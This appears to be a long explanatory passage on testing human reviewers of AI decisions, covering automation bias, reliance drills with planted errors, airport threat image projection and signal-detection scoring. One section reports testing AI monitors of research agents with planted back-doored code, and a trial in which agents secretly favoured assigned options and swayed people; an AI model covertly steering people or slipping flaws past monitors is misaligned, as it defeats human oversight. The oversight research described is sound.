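The 2026 text mentions independence where the 2011 guidance mentioned incentives. These differ because a critic can report to a separate department and still gain nothing by objecting. The new guidance still addresses incentives to some extent, warning of conflicts of interest between groups that develop models and groups that validate them. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

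The OCC's new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a credit-scoring model but not to a chatbot that drafts refusal letters. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. Banks must work out their own controls for tools outside its scope. In April, the OCC said that the regulators would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

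### Who dares to object

Even a reviewer with expertise and formal authority may keep quiet if the organisation has taught her to trust the model or rewards her for agreeing with it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates the effect of training and doctrine with two American missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can detect and identify incoming aircraft and missiles, and fire without human input if their operators allow it.

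In 2002, the Army instructed its crews to use Patriot's automatic engagement mode by default, partly because crews have very little time to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics later said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot misidentified two friendly aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person had confirmed the wrong target. These operators had the authority to refuse, but they had learned from their training and the system's earlier successes to trust it and act quickly. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board also found fault with the displays, software and operating procedures, so automation bias was not the only cause.

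The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so manually even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. But in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. A culture that encourages people to overrule the system can also lead them to reject correct output.

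The comparison is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of culture, because the two services fought different battles 15 years apart and the Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, after the Vincennes disaster. The manual warns sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty, but requires them to assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and they get no correct response. In a challenge meeting too, a rule about what to do when doubts remain can decide the outcome. In the benefits office, the rule might be to pay the claimant's rent for two weeks while someone looks for the solicitor's letter, because the office can recover the money more easily than she can recover her home.

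An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows that human review can also fail when there is no emergency. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. 460 participants decided alone, and 474 saw advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The other 477 saw advice from a model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

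Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, and their review did not prevent the discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, since people could overrule its advice to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) summarises the results as showing that participants largely ignored the AI's advice. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the discriminatory model influenced them, but in both accounts human review did not make the decisions fair.

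The way participants were paid may have affected their decisions. Participants who hired someone earned more if that person did well on an arithmetic task, and lenders earned whatever the borrower paid back. Nobody earned anything for treating applicants fairly. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. The EDPS reports this finding alongside the experiment with 1,400 professionals, but it appears to come from the 13 who volunteered for the follow-up. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

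Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with tax records, and differences often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and the understanding to override the system, but many processed notices without proper review because management set targets for the number issued.

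A daily target can discourage staff from objecting to the model even when their manager encourages it. Suppose a caseworker must finish 40 claims in a seven-hour day, or one every 10.5 minutes. If preparing an objection and attending the meeting take 42 minutes, she finishes four fewer claims and misses her target. The office could count each objection as four completed claims. To avoid rewarding weak objections, it should give this credit only when she cites a specific fact or document, whether or not she wins the argument.

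### When the meeting becomes a ritual

Sceptics may object that people will soon learn to perform these meetings without taking them seriously. The critic raises the usual doubts, the manager thanks her, and the group approves the recommendation. This is a real danger, and the evidence on devil's advocates gives some reason to expect it. But an office can watch for signs of it in its own records:

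| Sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Objections never change a decision | How often a meeting reverses, delays or adds a condition to a recommendation | The model was right in the cases discussed |
| Critics repeat the same general doubts | How many objections cite a fact or document from the file | The model has a recurring fault that nobody has fixed |
| Critics request no evidence, or never receive it | The number of requests and how many the office meets | The files are already complete |
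| The reasons for overruling critics are blank or copied | The wording across several months of records | Several cases raised the same point of law |
| The decision comes before the discussion | Whether the letter to the claimant predates the meeting | Someone prepared a draft to save time |
| Few people are willing to be the critic | Who takes the role, and how their managers later rate them | The team is short of staff |

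The first sign, an unbroken run of approvals, is informative only after enough meetings. Suppose one recommendation in ten should be changed and the meeting would catch every one. The chance that ten meetings would change nothing is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. For 30 meetings, it is 0.9³⁰, about 4%. The run therefore means little after ten meetings but should worry the office after 30. If the cases are sampled at random and the model is wrong less often than this, the office will need more meetings to tell.

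Meetings that often change decisions are not necessarily working well, because a persuasive critic can talk a manager out of a correct recommendation. The office should have an expert who did not attend review a sample of the cases without knowing what the group decided. Suppose the group changed eight recommendations in 40 meetings, and the expert finds six of the changes right and two wrong. The meetings then produced four more correct decisions than the model would have alone. The expert should also review cases where the manager overruled the critic. If many of those objections were sound, the problem lies with the manager or the rules she has to follow, rather than with the critics.

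An office that does not want to wait 30 meetings can add a closed case to the agenda in which the model's recommendation is known to have been wrong, without telling the group which case it is.

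## Drills that plant errors in the model's output

A reliance drill plants a known mistake in a model's output to test reviewers who work alone, much as putting a known mistake on a meeting's agenda tests a group. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes how to run one. Reviewers who reject the mistake pass, and the organisers treat those who accept it as possibly over-reliant on the model.

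A caseworker who accepts a wrong pension calculation in a drill has possibly relied too much on the model. But she may know nothing about foreign pensions, in which case she would have gone wrong without the model too. This is one reason to try each file first on colleagues who don't see the model's output.

### The procedure in five steps

Hunter and colleagues explain the procedure with an imaginary medical practice, where an AI assistant drafts replies to patients' emails. A busy doctor can edit a draft or send it as it is.

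The organisers first decide how to impair the model. The planted mistake must be serious enough to matter but not too obvious. Doctors rarely get medical facts wrong, so any error that could harm a patient makes the model's draft worse than the doctor's own reply, and one small but important mistake is enough. The mistake must be more serious in work where people need a roughly right answer quickly, because a small slip there is no reason to reject the output. If the organisers don't know how serious a mistake must be, they can plant mistakes of varying seriousness and see which ones staff let through.

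Trainers can plant errors by editing the output by hand or by instructing the model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to give a false answer with a short, convincing explanation. When they asked it which disorder produces a certain heart sound, it named a valve disease. The right answer was a hole in the heart, which the model usually gave without the instruction. Instructing the model takes less work than editing by hand, but the resulting mistakes may not resemble those the model makes by itself. Someone who knows the subject should read each altered output before a reviewer sees it.

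The second step is to assess the risk. A drill that interrupts normal work without warning shows most accurately how people behave, but a drill in a separate test environment is safest. In the medical practice, the software stops doctors from sending emails during a drill. Most of these emails are not urgent, and a doctor who needs to reply at once can suspend the drill.

The third step is to run the drill. The assistant adds a mistake to about one email in a thousand, and the system flags any doctor who tries to send an email with the mistake still in it. At this rate, a doctor who sends 30 emails a day on 220 days a year would see about seven planted mistakes a year. Seven results are too few to judge one doctor reliably, but a hospital with 100 such doctors would collect about 660.

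Afterwards, the organisers correct anything a doctor did because of the planted mistake and check for less obvious harm. Staff may become anxious about the next trick or start rejecting good advice. Some may switch to AI tools from the internet that the organisers can't monitor, which would leave patients worse off than before the drill.

The last step is to correct over-reliance. In the mildest correction, the system alerts the doctor to the mistake immediately. Someone who keeps missing planted errors might take a course on checklists and other ways to stay alert. If many doctors miss them, Hunter and colleagues suggest looking for a fault in the organisation. The organisation might then add safeguards, redesign the decision or, in the extreme case, stop using the AI.

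### What nobody has tested yet

Hunter and colleagues propose the method without testing it. They sketch a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two unscored questions with planted mistakes and feedback. The drill would have helped if the third group followed less bad advice than the second without scoring lower overall. The trial would be easy to run but would not show whether the effect lasts for months in a busy clinic.

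No account of a live reliance drill seems to have been published since. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) looked at companies where AI agents do much of the research and other AI systems monitor them. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures in records of agents' work to test the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has publicly shared a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

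One proposal is to plant flaws, such as code with a hidden back door, and measure the share that gets past both monitors and people. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Most planted flaws would therefore never reach a person, and the share would mainly reflect how few records people read. To measure how well people spot flaws, the organisers would have to put some among the 50 records that people read.

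For major decisions that a company reserves for people, Pistillo and colleagues suggest counting how many deliberately flawed proposals staff override. They cite a trial in which people 86% of the time chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Because an agent can favour a good option, the trial shows that agents influenced people's choices but doesn't measure how often people miss flawed proposals.

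### Older tests with known answers

Airports have much more experience with planted targets. Threat Image Projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat immediately learns that it was fictional, and she also gets feedback on threats she missed. The airport records her hit rate, the share of fictional threats she finds. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. The EDPS recommends similar techniques for people who oversee automated decisions, along with other "awareness checkpoints" such as short questions about a scenario.

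Unlike a reliance drill, TIP gives the screener no recommendation to accept or reject. She searches the image herself, so her hit rate measures her attention and skill but not her willingness to contradict a model.

The fictional threats must also look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 images from the airport's own machines. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. In some images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse. The screeners found these problems in 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

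Screeners at that airport found 88% of the fictional threats, though they may have caught some by recognising them as fakes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much TIP overstates screeners' performance, but they are a good reason not to treat a TIP score as the detection rate for real weapons.

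A benefits office can make the same mistake. If the organisers type planted rents as "£650" and the model always writes "£650.00", caseworkers will learn to look for missing pence. After a drill, the organisers could mix planted errors with genuine ones and ask a few caseworkers to tell them apart. If they do better than chance, the planted errors need to look more like the genuine ones.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, American rules require medical laboratories to undergo proficiency testing, in which they process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. The test can work even if a laboratory knows which samples are tests, because it does not know the answers. But it shows little about how staff treat a sample that they believe nobody will check.

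Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes a related idea, "mystery shopping", on the *Human review* page of its AI audit toolkit. The ICO lists it as an option to consider rather than a way to meet its expectations. It describes exercises "where deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI", and says this "ensures human reviewer input is meaningful".

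The ICO's wording is ambiguous. Read literally, it says that organisers wait until a reviewer disagrees with the model and then give her misleading information, perhaps to see whether she abandons a sound judgement. The ICO may instead have meant that organisers give her misleading information to see whether she disagrees, which would be a reliance drill. Either test could be useful, but an office should say which one it ran, because the first measures whether a reviewer stands by her objection under pressure and the second measures whether she notices an error.

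### Why people miss rare errors

Airports use TIP partly because real weapons are so rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. Training doesn't protect people from the effect, which also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers.

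Real screening is often at the low end of that range. About three or four women in every 1,000 screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the share of targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

When targets are rare, people decide sooner that nothing is there. They also become less willing to report a target, so their false alarms fall along with their hits, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. In an office with an accurate model, a low false-challenge rate may therefore mean that caseworkers have almost stopped challenging anything.

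Slowing people down does not reliably stop them from missing rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the screen a person had not looked at. A burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback had worked in earlier research, though *Individual differences* notes that it also increased false alarms.

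Becker and colleagues tested this method with 102 students, who searched screens of 12 letters for a T among Ls. In one block of 250 screens, 10% contained a T and the students received no feedback. Another block had 250 such screens plus 50 extra ones with feedback. For some students, all 50 extra screens contained a T and appeared at random points in the block. For the others, half contained a T and all 50 came together in the middle.

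Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts in the block with extra screens. False alarms stayed below 2.2% and did not detectably increase. Students also took longer to conclude that a screen had no T, averaging 2.99 seconds compared with 2.76.

Later experiments tested why this worked. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew students' attention to similar shapes rather than making them inspect more items. The researchers concluded that planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

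If the same holds for caseworkers, planting only outdated rents will make them better at noticing outdated rents but may do little to help them notice missing jobs. Organisers should plant a mixture of the errors that matter. But searching for a letter is much simpler than reading a claim, and none of these experiments included a model's recommendation.

The same mechanism makes the drill unlike ordinary work. In the version with random extra screens, the share of screens with a T rose from 10% (25 of 250) to 25% (75 of 300). Because staff in such a drill see errors more often than usual, their catch rate will probably be higher than in an ordinary week.

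How much this matters depends on the model's error rate. If the benefits model gets 5% of claims wrong, planting errors in another 1% raises the total to 6%, and caseworkers may hardly notice. If the model gets only 0.1% wrong, the same drill makes errors 11 times as common. An office with a very accurate model could run the drill all year, as airports do with TIP. The higher error rate would then be part of ordinary work, and the catch rate would reflect how staff normally check.

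But if most of the errors that staff find are planted, staff may start to treat every error as part of the drill. A caseworker who finds a mistake should always follow the normal procedure. If the mistake was planted, the system should tell her only after she has rejected it.

An office should also compare the drill with other uses of the same time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. If reviewers can work separately, having a second person assess the riskiest claims may be a better use of that time.

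### Choosing the conditions

The choices that make a drill more realistic usually make it riskier or harder on staff:

| Choice | What the office gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Staff don't know which files are tests | A result closer to everyday checking | Some trust, especially if staff don't know that drills take place |
| Staff know which files are tests | Practice at rejecting and reporting an error | Evidence that they would notice one unprompted |
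| Live work | The real queue, interruptions and targets | Certainty that no planted error escapes |
| A copy of the system | Safety for claimants | The pressure of real work |
| Subtle errors | Evidence of what normal checking misses | A clear result, since a miss may come from lack of knowledge |
| Obvious errors | A sign of who is not reading the files | Evidence about errors that are harder to see |

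A good compromise for the benefits office is to tell staff that drills will take place over the next three months, but not which files are involved. The organisers put old, closed claims into the live queue with new names and dates. Caseworkers then face their usual workload, but no real claimant is waiting for a decision on the planted claims. The phone number in each planted file should reach an organiser, because a conscientious caseworker may call to check.

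Using old claims as tests takes up caseworkers' time. If a caseworker handles 40 claims a day over 20 working days, and one claim in every 100 is a test, she gets eight tests a month. At 10.5 minutes each, they take 84 minutes, so her target should fall by eight claims. In an office of 40 caseworkers, the drill produces 320 results a month, enough to compare several types of error. Some of the test claims must have correct recommendations, or staff who recognise an old claim will know to reject the recommendation.

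If the office alters recommendations on real claims instead, it needs a reliable way to stop a planted error from reaching anyone:

1. The software stores the model's genuine recommendation before showing the altered one, and adds the claim to a protected list.
2. When the caseworker signs the decision, the software checks the list before it sends a letter, changes a payment or passes data to another department. If the software cannot read the list, it holds every decision.
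3. If the claim is on the list, the caseworker sees what the organisers changed and whether she caught it. She then decides the claim again with the genuine recommendation.
4. At the end of each day, someone outside the drill compares the list with the letters and payments that went out.
5. If something has escaped, a named manager stops the drill, contacts the claimant and corrects the decision that day.

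The hold should take effect only after the caseworker signs, since a disabled button would give the test away. It cannot stop her from reading the wrong amount to the claimant over the phone or copying it into an email, so the organisers should immediately ask whether she has shared it. They should also label planted errors in the office's records. The ICO expects organisations to log when and why reviewers override AI decisions, and unlabelled drills would make the model look worse than it is. If the developers later train the model on the log, they could also be training it on false cases.

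The drill's special permissions can also create a risk. Google's *On fire drills and phishing tests* (2024) warns that attackers could use exceptions a company made for a security test and forgot to remove. Software that can secretly alter benefit recommendations would be at least as useful to a fraudster, so the office should restrict access to it and switch it off between drills.

### Where live drills are unacceptable

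Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, where misleading an operator is always too dangerous because interception could fail. For military staff who use AI to detect hostile activity, they allow drills only in a dedicated training environment, where long sessions can imitate the strain of staying alert. They also urge caution where people have little time, decisions are open-ended or irreversible, or few safeguards exist.

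By those criteria, drills for several civilian uses should also run on a copy of the system. An emergency dispatcher should never see a planted low priority during a real call. Spanish police should not see an artificially low VioGén score for a woman who has just reported an attack, because she could be killed if she goes without protection for even a few hours. A hospital should not alter diagnostic advice while a patient's treatment depends on it. Staff in all these settings can practise on closed cases, with a time limit if they normally work under time pressure.

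Airports run TIP on live equipment in safety-critical work, but it only adds a fictional threat and leaves the bag unchanged. If the screener misses the fictional gun, nobody boards with it, and if she finds it, a passenger waits a little longer. A planted error that hides a real danger is much riskier. The safer kind of error also depends on the job, because a fictional threat on a live air-defence screen could lead the crew to shoot down a real aircraft.

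### The case against surprise

A drill can damage relations with staff even if it harms no member of the public. Companies already have this problem with phishing tests, in which they send employees fake scam emails and record who clicks. Hunter and colleagues see these tests as a possible business model for reliance drills. Google argues that companies should stop running phishing tests, although American government rules for cloud services require Google to run them every year.

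Google's post compares phishing tests with early fire drills, which sometimes took people by surprise and timed how fast they got out. Google says those drills were more likely to cause injuries than to improve survival. Phishing tests likewise treat a failure as the individual's fault, and some require the company to switch off defences that would have stopped the email. Employees feel tricked by the security team and may trust it less in a real attack, when it needs them to act quickly. The tests also create thousands of needless reports for security staff.

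Google would replace phishing tests with an email that opens with "I am a Phishing Email" and asks the employee to report it. The company can then measure how many people complete the exercise, how soon the first report arrives, and how many arrive within one, four, eight and 24 hours. The benefits office could do the same with a file that opens with "This is a drill. The model has used last year's rent." The caseworker would find the current tenancy agreement, reject the recommendation and report the fault. The drill would show whether she knows the procedure and whether the software makes it easy to follow.

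Google reports no trial in which announced drills produced better results. It says survival in fires began to improve with wider doors, lighted exits and other engineering changes, and later with sprinklers. That history is stronger evidence for fixing the building, or in this case the model, than for announcing drills.

The fire comparison also omits the hardest part of a reviewer's job, which is noticing the problem. A fire alarm alerts people to the danger, and they only have to leave. A file marked as containing an error can't test whether a reviewer would have noticed the error herself. Only tests that staff don't recognise can measure everyday behaviour. Even these may overstate how well staff normally review, since people act differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues point out and one participant in the coding experiment showed.

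Most of Google's objections are about deception and blame, and an office can reduce both without revealing which files are tests. It can teach the procedure with announced drills, then announce a period in which some files will contain planted errors. It should also leave its normal safeguards on. If an on-screen warning usually catches an outdated rent figure, removing the warning for the drill makes caseworkers look worse at catching errors than they are.

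### Consent, debriefing and limits on discipline

Asking each employee for consent gives limited protection, because it is hard to refuse one's employer. The office should also consult staff or their union before the first drill and let them object to particular kinds of test. It should tell everyone in writing why it is running the drills, over what period, who will see individual results and what managers may do with them. A caseworker should be able to suspend drills without giving a detailed reason, for example after a distressing call from a claimant.

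CREST, a British research centre that studies security threats, similarly advises organisations not to run phishing tests in secret, because staff who discover a hidden test feel they are under surveillance. It also found that punishment is common. In its survey of how organisations manage security risks from staff, 42% had used disciplinary measures, 63% had informed an employee's manager and 15% had publicly named and shamed people. These figures cover security breaches in general, not only failed phishing tests.

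CREST also ran a laboratory experiment on ways to respond when someone clicks on a fake phishing email. Some participants got a brief training message, while others had to take a course or lost some of their payment. All three responses changed behaviour compared with a control group. Unlike the brief message, the course and the lost payment struck participants as relatively unfair and seemed to make them more anxious, and the course also reduced their productivity in the short term.

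For the benefits office, most of the debriefing can therefore fit on one screen. It should appear as soon as the caseworker signs the decision, and show her the planted error and the document that contradicts it. Caseworkers who caught the error should see the screen too, since some may have rejected the recommendation for the wrong reason. At the end of the drill, a short meeting can cover what the office learned and how often the model makes real errors. It is also the time to ask whether anyone has started using an outside chatbot to avoid the drills.

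A single missed error should never lead to discipline, because anyone can miss one and some are much harder to spot than others. The EDPS argues that after a failure, organisations should examine the tools, procedures and workload before blaming the person in charge. If 30 of 40 caseworkers accept the same outdated rent figure, the screen probably hides the date of the tenancy agreement, and training the caseworkers would not fix that.

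Airports take screeners off duty for low scores, but they apply the same standard to everyone, and a screener can return after passing a test. An office that wants to restrict someone's work would need similar protections and enough test files to score her fairly. Her manager should first check how many claims she had to finish on the days when she missed the errors.

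## Scoring a drill

To score a reviewer fairly, an office has to look at how she handles correct outputs as well as wrong ones. A caseworker who rejects every recommendation has a catch rate of 100%, the same as one who rejects only the planted errors. Their false-challenge rates are 100% and zero, respectively.

Results are harder to interpret when staff reject more of the model's wrong outputs but also more of its correct ones, because staff may have learned to recognise errors or only to distrust the model.

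### Separating skill from suspicion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise, and it can distinguish between these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying the theory to people who check AI for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

The theory assumes that every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs make her more suspicious on average, but some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look odd. She challenges an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her results therefore depend on how different wrong and correct outputs look to her, and on where she sets the threshold.

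Let *H* be the catch rate and *F* the false-challenge rate. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models that must decide when to act, are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

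The first result, *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the reviewer's sensitivity, or how well she tells wrong outputs from correct ones. It is zero if she challenges both equally often. The second, *c*, is her criterion, or how much suspicion she needs before she challenges an output. It is zero if she misses errors at the same rate as she challenges correct outputs, positive if she tends to let outputs through, and negative if she tends to challenge them.

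Suppose 20 caseworkers each review 10 planted errors and 40 correct outputs, take a course, and then do a similar drill:

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, *H* | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-challenge rate, *F* | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.51 | −0.16 |

After the course, the caseworkers were more suspicious of the model but no better at telling its correct outputs from its errors. Their criterion fell by 0.67, and their sensitivity did not improve. A manager who saw only the catch rate would miss this and call the course a success.

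The fall in *d*′ is too small to show that the staff became worse. It was less than 0.2, and the margin of error on the change would be about 0.3 either way even if all the results were independent. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much among wrong outputs as among correct ones. In a drill that mixes blatant and silent errors, it probably varies more among the wrong ones. If the spread were about 30% greater, the same level of skill would produce both columns of results. This is another reason to score blatant and silent errors separately.

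*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that a criterion can move while accuracy stays the same. In the experiment, 290 people in Britain judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, while others used different kinds of AI assistance based on output that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But compared with no assistance, a plain recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, which means that people in these groups needed less evidence before they said the theme was there.

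Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. If the same is true in an office, experienced caseworkers may recognise errors better than beginners but change their threshold just as much when they see a recommendation. But each participant made only 20 judgements, half of them in training.

### When more challenges are worth having

In the invented drill, one output in five was wrong. In ordinary work, the model might get only 2% wrong, which is 20 outputs in every 1,000. At the rates in the table, caseworkers would catch 12 of the 20 before the course and 16 after it. But false challenges would rise from 98 to 294, and the share of challenges that found a real error would fall from 11% to 5%. People also tend to challenge less when errors are rare, so catches and false challenges would probably both be lower than these figures.

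The course thus gains four catches at the cost of 196 false challenges, or 49 for each extra error caught. In general, let *V* be the value of catching an error and *K* the cost of a false challenge. If the model's error rate is *e*, the change is worth making when

*V* ÷ *K* > [(1 − *e*) ÷ *e*] × [rise in *F* ÷ rise in *H*].

Because both rates rose by 0.20, the break-even point depends only on the model's error rate. For the course to be worthwhile, the benefit of catching one error must outweigh the harm of 49 false challenges if the error rate is 2%, but only four if it is 20%. The same course could therefore be worthwhile for an office with a poor model but not for one with an accurate model.

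If each false challenge takes 10 minutes to check before the caseworker accepts the output, the extra 196 take about 33 hours, or roughly eight hours for each extra error caught. That seems worthwhile to stop a family from losing its home, but not to correct a rent figure that is £5 too high. The office should also count the delay to the 196 claimants.

The calculation changes if caseworkers sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong decision. If that happened in 5% of the extra false challenges, the course would create about 10 new mistakes and prevent four. The office would be better off without the course unless the four prevented mistakes were much more serious than the new ones.

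An office can also work out which threshold would suit it best. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how well the observer can detect it, and the ratio of costs to benefits. In the notation used here,

best *c* = ln{[(1 − *e*) ÷ *e*] × (*K* ÷ *V*)} ÷ *d*′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With an error rate of 2% and the caseworkers' original sensitivity of 1.53, the results are:

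| Value of catching an error | Best criterion | Catch rate | False-challenge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false challenges | 1.04 | 39% | 4% |
| 49 false challenges | 0 | 78% | 22% |
| 100 false challenges | −0.46 | 89% | 38% |

For minor errors, it makes sense for these caseworkers to miss more than half of them. Requiring everybody to catch 90% would waste a lot of time. For serious errors, the office would have to accept many false challenges or find a way to raise sensitivity, which improves both rates at once.

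*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who receive advice from AI. It helps to accept the advice more readily when the AI is more accurate than the person, and to be more sceptical when it is less accurate. The paper counts following correct advice as a hit, so a positive *c* means that a person tends to reject advice, which is the reverse of its meaning in a drill.

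### What ten planted errors can show

Before the course, a typical caseworker in the example caught six errors out of 10. That does not mean she would catch 60% of a much larger number. The Wilson interval gives a range of true catch rates that fit her result. If *p* is the share she caught, *n* is the number of planted errors and *k* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

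[*p* + *k*² ÷ 2*n* ± *k* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *k*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *k*² ÷ *n*).

For six out of 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%. If she then catches eight out of 10, it is about 49% to 94%. The two ranges overlap so much that her improvement could easily be luck. To measure her catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, the office would need roughly 90 planted errors. At eight test claims a month, that would take almost a year even if every claim contained an error.

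A perfect score causes a different problem, because *z*(1) is infinite and *d*′ has no usable value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction. It adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of chances, and does the same for false alarms. A caseworker who catches all 10 errors and challenges none of the 40 correct outputs gets corrected rates of 10.5/11 and 0.5/41, and a *d*′ of about 3.9. The office should apply the correction to everyone, and should not compare *d*′ between drills of different lengths, because the same perfect performance would give a higher score with 20 planted errors.

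The group's result is more reliable, but less so than the 200 trials suggest. Ten results from one caseworker tell the office less than one result from each of 10 caseworkers, because a careful person tends to catch many errors and a careless one few. The design effect measures how much information this repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of planted errors per person and *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between two results from the same person. If *ρ* were 1, everyone would catch either all the errors or none, and 200 trials would be worth only 20. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 200 trials carry as much information as about 71 independent ones. The 95% interval for the group's original catch rate is then 48% to 71%. An analyst who ignored the repetition would report 53% to 67%.

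Like results from the same person, results on the same file are correlated, because some errors are much easier to spot than others, as the coding study showed. If all 20 caseworkers see the same 10 errors, and the correlation between two results on the same file is also 0.2, the 200 trials give only as much information as about 30 independent trials. Adding 20 more caseworkers would help little, because the office would still be testing the same 10 errors. If it instead prepared 40 errors and showed each to five caseworkers, the 200 trials would be equivalent to about 56 independent trials.

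The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. After the first drill, an analyst can estimate both correlations from the results and use those estimates to plan the next drill. The office should also compare each caseworker's results before and after the course, because comparing two group averages ignores that the same people produced both sets of results.

### Estimating the errors that staff missed

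Planted errors can also help an office estimate how many real errors got through. Software testers call this error seeding. They add known faults to a program, see what share of them testing finds, and assume that it found the same share of the real ones.

Suppose organisers plant 20 errors in a month's claims. Caseworkers catch 12 of them and also find nine real errors. If they caught 60% of the real errors too, then

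estimated real errors = 9 ÷ (12 ÷ 20) = 15,

so about six real errors got past them. Someone must first confirm that the nine were errors, because any false challenges among them would inflate the estimate.

The estimate is rough. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 20 is about 39% to 78%, which would mean 12 to 23 real errors. Even this range is too narrow, because it doesn't account for the luck involved in finding nine of them.

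A larger problem is the assumption that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If the planted ones are easier, the office will overestimate the share of real errors its staff catch and underestimate how many they miss. For example, if staff caught 9 real errors and these were only 30% of the total, there were 30 real errors and 21 got through. If the organisers deliberately chose subtle errors, the estimate of missed errors would instead be too high.

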